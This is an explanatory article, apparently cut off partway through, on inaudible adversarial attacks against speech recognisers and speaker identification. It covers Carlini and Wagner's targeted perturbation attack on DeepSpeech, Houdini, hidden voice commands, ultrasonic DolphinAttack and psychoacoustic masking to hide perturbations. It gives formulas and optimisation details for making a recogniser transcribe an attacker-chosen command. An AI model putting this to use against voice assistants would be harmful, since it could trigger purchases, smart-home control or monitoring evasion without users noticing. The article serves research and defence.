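# Inaudible adversarial attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification, and how far they apply to polyphonic music

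## What is an inaudible attack on a speech system?

An inaudible attack on a speech system is a small, computed change to a recording that makes the system misinterpret it, while listeners notice little or no difference. The system may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a speaker identification system, which decides who is speaking. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example, a term from work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make a program name the wrong object. Most of the work on sound deals with speech. How far its results apply to polyphonic music, in which several notes or instruments sound at once, depends on details of the method and of human hearing.

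In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) started from a recording of someone saying "without the dataset the article is useless", which the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed correctly. They then added a quiet signal computed for that one recording, and DeepSpeech returned "okay google browse to evil dot com". Both versions are on the paper's web page, where Carlini and Wagner call the difference subtle and tell visitors to listen closely for it. In this literature, "inaudible" covers both signals that nobody can hear and signals that most people would overlook.

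The attacker adds a signal δ, called the perturbation, to an original recording x, called the carrier, and submits x + δ. The carrier need not contain speech. Carlini and Wagner also used four seconds of a Bach cello suite. DeepSpeech gave no text for the original clip, but after they added a perturbation it gave "speech can be embedded in music".

### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. DeepSpeech takes audio with 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A five-second sentence is therefore 80,000 numbers, and an attacker may change every one of them. The sampling rate also limits which frequencies a recording can capture.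 A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so a 16 kHz recording can only capture frequencies up to 8 kHz, which is enough for speech. Music files commonly use 44.1 kHz and reach about 22 kHz, slightly beyond the upper limit of human hearing.

Single samples reveal little about which vowel someone is pronouncing. What separates one vowel from another is mainly which frequencies are strong, so a recogniser usually begins with a short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and computes, for each frame, how strong each frequency is:

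X[m, k] = Σₙ w[n] · x[mH + n] · e^(−2πikn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1

Here m numbers the frames, k numbers the frequencies, N is the length of a frame in samples, H is the step from one frame to the next, and w is a window that fades out the frame's edges. At 16 kHz, a frame of 20 milliseconds has 320 samples, which puts the frequencies 50 Hz apart. The result is a complex number whose size gives the strength of that frequency and whose angle gives its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. Recognisers of this kind keep the size and drop the phase. A spectrogram plots the logarithm of the sizes, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The online *Speech Recognition Course* uses time steps of 10 milliseconds.

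Many recognisers then reduce the spectrum to a handful of values called features. They sum it over bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as the ear resolves pitch, and then compress the sums. In CMU Sphinx, an older recogniser that Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) attacked in *Hidden Voice Commands*, this step leaves 13 numbers per frame.

A neural network turns the features into probabilities. For each of its 50 frames per second, DeepSpeech's network gives a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder then picks a likely sequence, merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "hh-e-l-lo" becomes "hello". Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked the Kaldi toolkit in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. Kaldi's network instead estimates which phonetic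 unit each frame belongs to, and a search through a graph of pronunciations, vocabulary and grammar finds the most probable sequence of words.

No step in either chain checks whether a person would hear the same words. The first machine that recognised speech lacked this check too. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, it was a 1920s toy dog called Radio Rex, which moved when sound energy at 500 Hz released a spring. Any noise with enough energy at that frequency should have worked as well as the dog's name. A neural network uses far richer features, but they are still stand-ins for the words. The attacker searches for changes to the samples that shift these features a great deal but the audible sound very little. An attacker with access to the network can search using gradient descent, the procedure that also trains such networks.

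### Recognising the speaker

Speaker identification and speaker verification ignore the words. Their front end resembles a speech recogniser's, often with the same features, but a model then converts the whole recording into a single vector that represents the voice. People must first enrol by supplying recordings, and the system stores a vector for each person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two tasks by their outputs. An identification system takes a recording and outputs the name of one of the enrolled speakers, while a verification system takes a recording and a claimed identity and outputs yes or no.

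The number of possible outputs matters to the attacker. A speech recogniser can produce a very large number of sentences, while an identification system has one possible answer per enrolled speaker and a verification system can only accept or reject.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one output in advance and succeeds only if the system produces it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system produces any wrong output. Carlini and Wagner find untargeted attacks on transcription mostly uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" would count as a success, and they require their own attacks to produce the chosen phrase exactly. Untargeted attacks are useful against speaker identification, because someone who wants to avoid recognition does not care whose name comes up instead. Lan and colleagues class every attack on speaker verification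 as targeted, because verification has only two possible answers.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit recordings and see the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Carlini and Wagner's attack is white-box, which assumes a generous level of access. Although white-box tests do not measure how likely an attacker is to have that access, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the main reason for using them, which is that they show how a system performs against the worst-case adversary.

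### How quiet is the perturbation?

Papers state the size of a perturbation in decibels, a logarithmic scale for ratios. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the carrier, ignoring signs:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( max|δ| / max|x| )

The value is negative whenever the perturbation is quieter than the carrier. The amplitude ratio is 10 raised to the power of the decibel value divided by 20. At −20 dB the ratio is 10^(−1), so the perturbation peaks at 10% of the carrier's peak amplitude. At −31 dB it is 10^(−1.55), or about 2.8%.

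| Level relative to the carrier | Share of the carrier's peak amplitude | Largest change to any sample, if the carrier peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −15 dB | 18% | about 1,780 |
| −20 dB | 10% | 1,000 |
| −31 dB | 2.8% | about 280 |
| −45 dB | 0.6% | about 56 |

The −31 dB figure is Carlini and Wagner's average over 100 recordings with ten target phrases each, and their attack succeeded on every target. They compare it to the difference in level between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Their claim that the altered recording is over 99.9% similar to the original seems to be based on power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude. The amplitude ratio is 0.028, and its square is about 0.0008. The perturbations varied widely, with 95% of them between −45 and −15 dB. A listener would probably notice one at the loud end, which has almost a fifth of the carrier's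 peak amplitude.

A second measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, is common in work on speaker recognition. Lan and colleagues define it as the power of the carrier divided by the power of the perturbation, so it is usually positive, and a larger number means a quieter perturbation. The change of sign is harmless, but the change from peaks to average power can mislead, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same measure. For example, the typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of speech with a few loud syllables and many pauses might be a tenth of its peak. If a perturbation stays close to 2.8% of that peak throughout, it is 31 dB below the carrier by the peak measure but only 11 dB below by average power.

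Neither measure is enough to determine whether people can hear the perturbation, which depends on where its energy falls. A loud sound can mask a quiet one close to it in time and frequency, but the same quiet sound has nothing to mask it during a pause.

### Hidden commands, ultrasound and cloned voices

Older attacks with similar names work differently. Hidden voice commands are sounds that a recogniser accepts as speech but people hear as noise. They have no carrier, because the attacker synthesises the whole sound. Carlini and colleagues (2016) built theirs for CMU Sphinx, partly by giving each speech sound only about four frames, where natural speech might take a dozen. This reduces human comprehension far more than it reduces the recogniser's accuracy. One command took 32 hours to compute. When they played it 100 times from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, Sphinx recognised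 it 82 times. Paid listeners made 377 transcriptions of such commands, and one had the right meaning.

Their black-box version, which they tried on phones with Google's recogniser, was much less reliable. The phones recognised 60% of the disguised commands, against 85% of ordinary ones, and people understood 41% of the disguised ones. The disguised "call 911" was even clearer to listeners than the ordinary recording. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) widened the range of targets, with successful attacks on 12 models, seven of them proprietary. But in all these cases anyone in the room hears an odd noise, even if they don't understand the command.

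DolphinAttack is inaudible in the strictest sense, since it uses ultrasound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, shifted a spoken command above 20 kHz and let the victim's own microphone shift it back down. (They call the ultrasonic tone a "carrier", which has nothing to do with the carrier recording above.) If m(t) is the command and f the ultrasonic frequency, the loudspeaker emits

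s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would pass on the ultrasonic signal s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft) unchanged, and the filter behind it would remove the signal because its frequency is too high. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output is closer to A·s + B·s². Squaring the cosine gives ½ + ½cos(4πft), so the term B·s² contains the low-frequency part ½B·(1 + m)², which equals B·m plus a constant and some distortion. The filter removes everything near f and 2f but lets the command m through as an ordinary audio signal.

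Zhang and colleagues used this attack on seven recognition systems across 16 devices, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi's navigation system. A later survey, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), puts its maximum range at about 175 cm. A similar method in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) worked from farther away, succeeding every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Echo at 2 metres.

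The weakness here is in the microphone, and the recogniser correctly processes the command it receives. Schönherr and colleagues add that the signal has to fit the particular microphone. A sound file sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain such an attack, because it cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz. It can contain a perturbation to a carrier, because the perturbation occupies the same frequencies as the speech.

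Lan and colleagues mention impersonation, replay, speech synthesis and voice conversion as spoofing attacks on speaker verification. These attacks use a voice that resembles the victim's, so they might also fool a human listener. By contrast, when an attacker uses an adversarial perturbation, people still hear the original speaker, and only the system misidentifies the voice.

### What is there to gain, and what should a defender assume?

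What an attacker can gain depends on what the attacked system can do. Zhang and colleagues list opening a malicious website, starting a call that lets the attacker listen in, sending false messages and switching a phone to flight mode. Schönherr and colleagues point to unwanted purchases and, at worst, control of a smart home, including its cameras and alarms. These attacks are also appealing because one sound in a popular video or broadcast could reach many devices. An attacker can also stop speech from being transcribed. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe nothing from clear speech, which would help somebody get a recording past automatic monitoring. Against speaker recognition systems, the attacker's goal is to pass as an enrolled user or to avoid being recognised.

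Much of this list comes from attacks that used ultrasound or noise to cross a room. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and the researchers judged the real-world threat limited for that reason. Their attack fits a service that accepts sound files directly. NIST's account of evasion attacks outside the laboratory covers face recognition, phishing detection and malware, but includes no case from speech. In the phishing case, the attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. An ordinary spoken command is attractive to anyone who wants to misuse a voice assistant because it is also simple. Schönherr and colleagues recall that undisguised speech in television advertisements has already triggered purchase commands on Amazon devices.

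A defender cannot assume that the attacker will make little effort. Relying on the owner to overhear a suspicious command gives no protection against a signal that the owner does not notice. Keeping the model secret helps less than it seems to, because an attack developed on one model can also work on another, and the attacker can do the trial and error beforehand, unobserved. The defender should also assume that the attacker knows which defence is in place and has tuned the perturbation to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak adversaries, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

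## How can a recording be made to transcribe as a chosen sentence?

Before 2018, attackers who wanted a recogniser to output a chosen phrase had to synthesise the whole sound, as with hidden voice commands. Researchers could make a speech system fail by altering an existing recording, but they could not freely choose the output. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong, 2017) perturbed raw recordings with little loss of sound quality, and sharply lowered the accuracy of neural networks that analyse how people speak rather than what they say. Those experiments counted any wrong answer as a success. Producing a particular sentence is harder because a recogniser outputs a long string of characters, and every one has to match.

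Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, came closest. They wanted to raise a recogniser's word error rate directly, which gradient descent cannot do. The word error rate is a count, so it stays constant while the samples change slightly and then jumps when a word flips. Their substitute is smooth:

ℓ_H = P[ g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the one the network predicts, g is the network's score for a transcript, and ℓ is the word error rate of ŷ against y. γ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the wrong transcript's score increases relative to the correct one's, so it has a gradient that gradient descent can use. Multiplying by ℓ weights that gradient by the word errors the attacker wants.

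Houdini worked as an untargeted attack. The researchers tried it on 2,620 audiobook segments and a network similar to DeepSpeech 2, a research model from Baidu. Without any attack, the network got 12% of the words wrong. With the smallest perturbation they used, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack that used the network's ordinary training loss. Two transcripts in the paper also show that Google's voice app garbled altered recordings the researchers played to an Android phone.

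Before these attacks, Cisse and colleagues ran a listening test in which about 100 people heard an original clip and an altered one, then said which of the two a third clip matched. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers concluded that people could not tell the clips apart. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they collected at least nine judgements on each of 100 clips, and if those judgements were independent, guessing would produce a gap of that size only about one time in forty.

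To make the network output a target phrase, the team altered the recording step by step, starting each step from the previous altered recording. When the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript was wrong but didn't match the target. Similar-sounding targets gave closer results, but still not exact matches. From a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", with the target "a green thank saint frenzier", they got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images.

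### How a recogniser scores a whole sentence

Carlini and Wagner overturned that conclusion within a year, using a loss that speech researchers already used for training. A training set for speech recognition consists of recordings and their transcripts, but nobody has marked which frame, a hundredth of a second of audio, belongs to which letter. A fixed rule such as ten frames per letter fails because people speak at different rates. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (CTC), avoided the problem by adding up the probabilities of every possible way to spread the letters over the frames.

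CTC is the reason why DeepSpeech's network gives each frame a probability for the blank, which stands for no letter, as well as for the letters and the space. One choice of symbol per frame is an alignment, and the decoder's two steps, merging repeats and then deleting blanks, turn it into text. Written with a dash for the blank, the alignment

a a b – – b

reduces to "abb". The blanks in the middle keep the two b's apart. If both blanks were b's instead, all the b's would merge and the text would be "ab". For the same reason, as Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, points out, an alignment for "hello" needs a blank between the two l's, or it collapses to "helo".

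Many alignments produce the same text. Over three frames, "ab" has five of them: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. The probability of an alignment π is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase p is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

P(π | x) = ∏ᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)

P(p | x) = Σ P(π | x), over every π that reduces to p

CTC loss = −log P(p | x)

Here yᵢ(k) is the probability of symbol k in frame i. Hannun puts the number of alignments in the sum at almost 10⁴⁰ for a text of 50 characters over 100 frames. A program can still calculate the sum quickly by merging partial alignments that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame and adding their probabilities. The result consists only of sums and products of the network's outputs, so it has a gradient. In training, gradient descent uses it to adjust the network's parameters and make the correct transcript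 more probable. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed, replace the correct transcript with the target phrase, and use the gradient to adjust the recording.

The recogniser must still pick one text, and searching every possible text takes too long. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting alignment to a text. Beam search follows several candidate texts at once and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each.

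Greedy decoding and beam search can return different texts even for a recording of two frames. Suppose that in each frame the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Greedy decoding takes two blanks and returns an empty text, whose probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But "a" has three alignments (aa, a– and –a), whose probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, so beam search returns "a".

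### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner called DeepSpeech state of the art in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, but their results describe the model Mozilla offered at the time, which is now obsolete. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* page lists the project as discontinued, and Mozilla archived the code in June 2025. Coqui, which has also stopped maintaining its open-source speech recognition toolkit, noted a shift towards newer models such as Whisper. CTC has lasted longer, and Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025) still use it to train small recognisers from large ones in *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*.

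Carlini and Wagner began with the problem they wanted to solve:

minimise dBₓ(δ)

subject to C(x + δ) = t and −M ≤ x + δ ≤ M

C is the whole recogniser, including the decoder, and t is the target phrase. M is 2¹⁵, the limit for a 16-bit sample, which a program can enforce by clipping. The requirement that the transcript equal t is hard to optimise for, because most small changes to δ leave the transcript unchanged and so give gradient descent no slope to follow.

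The usual remedy, which they took from work on images, is to replace the requirement with a penalty:

minimise dBₓ(δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

The loss ℓ measures how far the recogniser is from returning t, and the constant c sets the weight of ℓ relative to the size of the perturbation. Ideally, ℓ would reach zero exactly when the transcript becomes t. A CTC loss of zero guarantees the right transcript, because the target then has probability 1, but the transcript can be right while the loss is still well above zero. In the two-frame example, beam search returns "a" even though the loss for "a" is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. In one case that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript became correct once the loss fell below 10. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which can still be the highest of any text when the remaining probability is spread over a vast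 number of others. An optimiser that keeps lowering CTC loss after the transcript is correct still produces a working attack, but not the quietest one.

The size term needed a change too. The decibel measure depends only on the single largest sample of the perturbation. A gradient step lowers that sample, another becomes the largest, and the optimisation tends to oscillate instead of settling. So they moved the decibel measure into a cap and penalised the sum of the squared samples, ‖δ‖², in its place:

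minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t)

subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The attacker starts with a loose cap τ. Each time the optimiser finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers τ and continues from there, until the optimiser finds no solution. Lowering τ by 6 dB roughly halves the largest change allowed to any sample. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which used the same attack on a later version of DeepSpeech, records the round of the first successful perturbation separately from the round of the best one.

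### Working back to the samples

Each step of the optimisation requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample. The chain rule supplies it, working backwards through the recogniser:

∂ℓ/∂x = (∂F/∂x)ᵀ · (∂y/∂F)ᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂y

F stands for the features and y for the frame probabilities. The last factor shows which symbols' probabilities need to rise or fall, the middle factor translates this into changes to the features, and the first translates those into changes to the waveform. Any neural network library can compute the middle factor. Feature extraction was harder to handle, and earlier work on hidden voice commands had struggled with it. But it consists of a Fourier transform, sums over frequency bands and logarithms, which all have derivatives except at isolated points, such as a band with no energy. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole chain, so they could optimise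 the waveform samples directly. If they had optimised only the features, they would still have had to find a sound with those features.

Because of the logarithm, a small change has the most effect in quiet bands. If a band has amplitude A, the derivative of its log power with respect to A is 2/A, so the same small added amplitude shifts the feature ten times as much in a band with a tenth of the amplitude. Nothing in the formulas so far steers the optimiser away from adding sound to quiet passages, where listeners are also more likely to notice it.

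The optimiser works on the whole recording at once, which lets it account for the effect of each change on later parts of the transcript. DeepSpeech's network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from each frame to the next, so a change near the start of a recording can alter letters that come out later. Carlini's earlier hidden commands were built one frame at a time, a method that does not suit such a network well.

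*Audio Adversarial Examples* searches for the perturbation with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 10 and at most 5,000 steps. That rate would be very large for training a network, but here the optimiser adjusts audio samples whose values run into the tens of thousands. Rounding can undo a perturbation that only just works, because the optimiser works with fractions while a sound file stores whole numbers. Adding a little random noise during the optimisation prevents this, because the optimiser then has to find a perturbation that still works after small changes. The rounding problem and its fix appear only in the paper's slides.

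### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB comes from the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. For each recording, they chose ten targets at random, excluding any that could not fit into it. The attack produced the exact target wording in all 1,000 cases.

Because every attack succeeded, the attacks can be compared only by the loudness of the added perturbation. Each extra character in the target sentence required about 0.1 dB more, so a target 30 characters longer needs a perturbation about 3 dB louder, or 1.4 times the amplitude. Longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, although the researchers could not show this with statistical significance.

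One example took about an hour on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, all 1,000 pairs would take one card about six weeks. Computing ten examples in parallel cut the time to a few minutes each, with some individual adjustment afterwards. That is fast enough for somebody who prepares a file in advance, but the attack can't alter live speech because it needs the complete recording before it starts.

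The network's frame rate limits the length of the target sentence. DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame at 50 frames per second, so no recording can yield more than 50 characters per second. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, is roughly 15 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached the limit of 50, but with an average distortion of −18 dB, so the perturbation's peak amplitude was about an eighth of the carrier's. At this density every frame must produce a character, which leaves no frame for the blank that separates two identical letters, so a phrase with a double letter would not fit.

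In a less extreme case from their slides, the original sentence is "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", which has 50 characters with spaces. DeepSpeech transcribed the altered version as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "It was the best of times" to "the epoch of incredulity". This passage has 164 characters, which take at least 3.3 seconds at the maximum rate.

Removing speech from the transcript was much easier than replacing it. A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make any phrase transcribe as silence. The attacker could make the empty text the target, but Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by accepting any output made up only of spaces and blanks. Either symbol can then be the most probable in a given frame, as long as no letter is. The task may also be easy because trained CTC networks, as Graves and colleagues observed, tend to output short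 spikes of letters separated by confident blanks, so in many frames the attacker would have nothing to change.

Long recordings make better carriers partly because sounds are easy to silence. A long sentence contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress those that don't fit and keep a sequence that is already close to the target. In a short recording, the perturbation has to supply more of the target's letters. Carriers without speech are harder still, and five-second clips of classical music needed louder perturbations and more steps.

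### A quieter perturbation, and its price

CTC loss wastes part of the perturbation on letters that already match the target. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already returns "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when the recogniser gives the A a higher probability, so the optimiser uses some of the perturbation for that. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes the result as needless distortion in passages where the attack has already succeeded.

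Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a second loss, which disappears in every frame where the attack has done its work. For a frame with target symbol k, it is

ℓ(y, k) = max( max_{j≠k} y(j) − y(k), 0 )

This loss is the highest score among the other symbols minus the target symbol's score, or zero if the target scores higher. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise success and contradicts its explanation. If the target D scores 0.30 and X scores 0.45, the loss is 0.15. Once D scores higher than X, the loss is zero, and only the term ‖δ‖² still affects that part of the recording, by making the perturbation quieter.

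Such a loss requires a target symbol for every frame, so it needs a fixed alignment. Trying all alignments is out of the question. Instead, Carlini and Wagner first ran the attack with CTC loss and read off the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. They kept this alignment fixed and started a second optimisation from the perturbation they already had:

minimise ‖δ‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, πᵢ)

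subject to dBₓ(δ) < τ

Each frame now has its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight for the whole phrase would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which would make it too large for the rest. These changes lowered the average from −31 to −38 dB, which means the peak amplitude of the perturbation dropped from 2.8% of the carrier's to about 1.3%.

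However, the quieter perturbation works reliably only against greedy decoding. The new loss reaches zero once the target symbol is the most probable in every frame, even by a narrow margin, which is all that greedy decoding needs. Beam search adds up the probabilities of alignments that produce the same text, so a different text can still score higher overall. In the two-frame example, if the fixed alignment is two blanks, the new loss is already zero because the blank has a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 in both frames, yet beam search returns "a". CTC loss avoids this problem because it adds up the same alignments that beam search does. A recogniser may also combine its beam search with a language model, which favours likely sequences of words and can overturn a narrow lead. Hannun describes this as a common way to improve accuracy.

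When Carlini and Wagner ran the quieter examples through a beam search decoder, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original. The attacks still failed by Carlini and Wagner's own rule, because the transcripts did not match the target exactly. DeepSpeech comes with a beam search decoder, as Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.6* (2019) explains, so the −38 dB figure applies to a simplified version of the system. The −31 dB figure is the better guide to what an attack on DeepSpeech required.

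### Why one step is not enough

An attacker would prefer to compute the gradient once rather than thousands of times. For images this often works. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Applied to audio samples, it is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist largely because neural networks behave almost linearly near an input. If the loss were linear, one gradient would give the direction all the way to the target, and many tiny changes in the right direction would add up to a large effect.

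Carlini and Wagner tested this by following the loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One ran in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found by iteration. The loss initially fell faster along the first line, but it levelled off before it was low enough to produce the target transcript. Along the second line, it fell more slowly at the start but eventually became low enough.

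The distances are small: the published version of *Audio Adversarial Examples* plots them up to about 3,000, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. In a five-second recording with 80,000 samples, a distance of 3,000 would mean a typical change of 11 units per sample, on a scale that goes up to 32,767. Even over these small distances, the first gradient stops being a useful guide. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linear feature extraction and to the recurrent network, which applies its own non-linear functions at every frame. Iteration avoids this problem by computing a new gradient after each small step.

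A single step was enough for untargeted attacks, although iteration did the same with less distortion. This fits the rest of the evidence, since an untargeted attack only needs another symbol to outscore the original letter somewhere in the recording, while a targeted attack needs the right symbols to score highest throughout.

Iteration alone does not explain why Carlini and Wagner succeeded where Houdini had fallen short, because Cisse and colleagues also worked in repeated steps, and on a network trained with CTC. The two attacks used different losses and may also have differed in the number of steps and the limits on the perturbation, but neither paper tests which difference mattered. In their slides, Carlini and Wagner say that replacing the loss with CTC loss is the only change an image attack needs, but then list many other adjustments that make it work in practice.

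## How is the perturbation kept below the threshold of hearing?

People can often hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, because the cap on how much any sample can change is the same throughout the recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that this adds a small amount of noise throughout. Suppose the carrier peaks at 10,000 and the cap is 31 dB below that, so no sample may change by more than about 280. During a loud vowel, a change that size is easy to miss. In a pause, where the background noise might have an amplitude of 50, the perturbation can be more than five times as strong as everything else in the recording. The cap is also stricter than necessary during the vowel, which could hide a larger change.

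Some recent work, such as *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), still relies only on a limit on the perturbation's peak amplitude to try to keep the added noise imperceptible. The alternative is to calculate how much added sound a listener would fail to notice at each moment and frequency, and to keep the perturbation within those limits. Music compression depends on the same calculation, so audio engineers already had a method for it.

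### What the ear misses

Even in silence, people cannot hear sounds below a certain level, which depends on the frequency. This threshold in quiet is a sound pressure level, measured against a fixed reference close to the faintest audible tone. Qin and colleagues approximate it, for a frequency f in hertz, as

ATH(f) = 3.64·(f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5·e^(−0.6·(f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001·(f/1000)⁴

The formula gives a hearing threshold of 23 dB at 100 Hz, about 3 dB at 1 kHz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz, close to where the ear is most sensitive. At 16 kHz the threshold is 66 dB.

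A second sound raises the threshold for frequencies near its own. This effect is frequency masking, and the louder sound is the masker. Its reach depends on how the inner ear separates frequencies. Each place in the inner ear responds to a band of them, roughly 100 Hz wide for low sounds and thousands of hertz wide for the highest. The Bark scale uses these critical bands as its unit, with 24 of them between 20 Hz and 16 kHz:

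b(f) = 13·arctan(0.76·f/1000) + 3.5·arctan((f/7500)²)

A step of 100 Hz is about one Bark near 150 Hz but only 0.07 Bark near 8 kHz. The Bark scale simplifies the masking calculation because masking curves have a similar shape on it whatever the masker's frequency.

MP3 uses masking to save space. As Schönherr and colleagues describe, the encoder takes in blocks of 576 samples, groups their frequencies into bands and calculates how much each band can change before a listener notices. It can then store the values in each band less precisely, because the noise from rounding should stay below that threshold. An attacker can do the same calculation and add a perturbation below the threshold instead of rounding noise.

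### A 60 dB tone and its neighbours

Suppose the carrier contains a steady 60 dB tone at 1 kHz, which is 8.51 on the Bark scale. With the constants that Qin and colleagues use, it produces the following masking threshold at a distance of Δb Bark:

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275·b + S(Δb)

S(Δb) = 27·Δb at or below the masker's frequency, where Δb ≤ 0

S(Δb) = (−27 + 0.37·max(P − 40, 0))·Δb above it

Here P is the level of the masker and b is its position in Bark. At 1 kHz, the threshold is 60 − 6.025 − 2.34 = 51.6 dB. It falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies but by only 27 − 0.37 × 20 = 19.6 dB per Bark towards higher ones, so a tone masks higher frequencies more than lower ones. The final threshold is the sum of T and the threshold in quiet, added as powers.

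| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −3.77 Bark | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 800 Hz | −1.37 Bark | 4.2 dB | 15.0 dB |
| 900 Hz | −0.66 Bark | 3.8 dB | 33.8 dB |
| 1,100 Hz | 0.62 Bark | 3.0 dB | 39.5 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 1.19 Bark | 2.7 dB | 28.3 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | 2.69 Bark | 1.7 dB | 3.5 dB |

A 30 dB component added at 1,100 Hz, with about 3% of the tone's amplitude, is 9.5 dB below the threshold there, so a listener should not hear it. At 800 Hz, the same component would be 15 dB above the threshold. Without the tone, it would be audible at either frequency.

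Louder maskers hide disproportionately more. Raising the tone from 60 to 80 dB flattens the slope toward higher frequencies to 12.2 dB per Bark and raises the threshold at 1,500 Hz from 3.5 to 39 dB. An attacker can therefore hide a much louder perturbation in loud speech than in quiet speech.

A frame of real speech contains many maskers. A frequency counts as a masker only if it is stronger than its immediate neighbours, lies above the threshold in quiet and is the strongest within half a Bark. The thresholds of all maskers add up as powers, so two maskers with thresholds of 30 dB at the same frequency give 33 dB together. Noise-like sounds mask more than pure tones do, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which makes their thresholds conservative.

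### Method one: slow down near the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues brought these thresholds into an attack on Kaldi. They compute the thresholds H once, from the original recording. At each step of the optimisation, they measure the level D of the change made so far in every time-frequency bin, meaning one frequency k in one frame t, and calculate the remaining room:

Φ*(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

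The attacker chooses λ, a tolerance in decibels. Negative values of Φ* become zero, and a rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 turns the rest into a factor Φ̂ for each bin. The gradient that passes back through the Fourier transform is then

∇X*(t, k) = ∇X(t, k) · Φ̂(t, k) · Ĥ(t, k)

A bin where the perturbation is far below the hearing threshold keeps most of its gradient, while a bin where it has reached the threshold gets a factor of zero. The second factor, Ĥ, is the hearing threshold scaled to between 0 and 1. Schönherr and colleagues added it because the first factor alone did not limit the perturbation enough in bins where very little change is acceptable.

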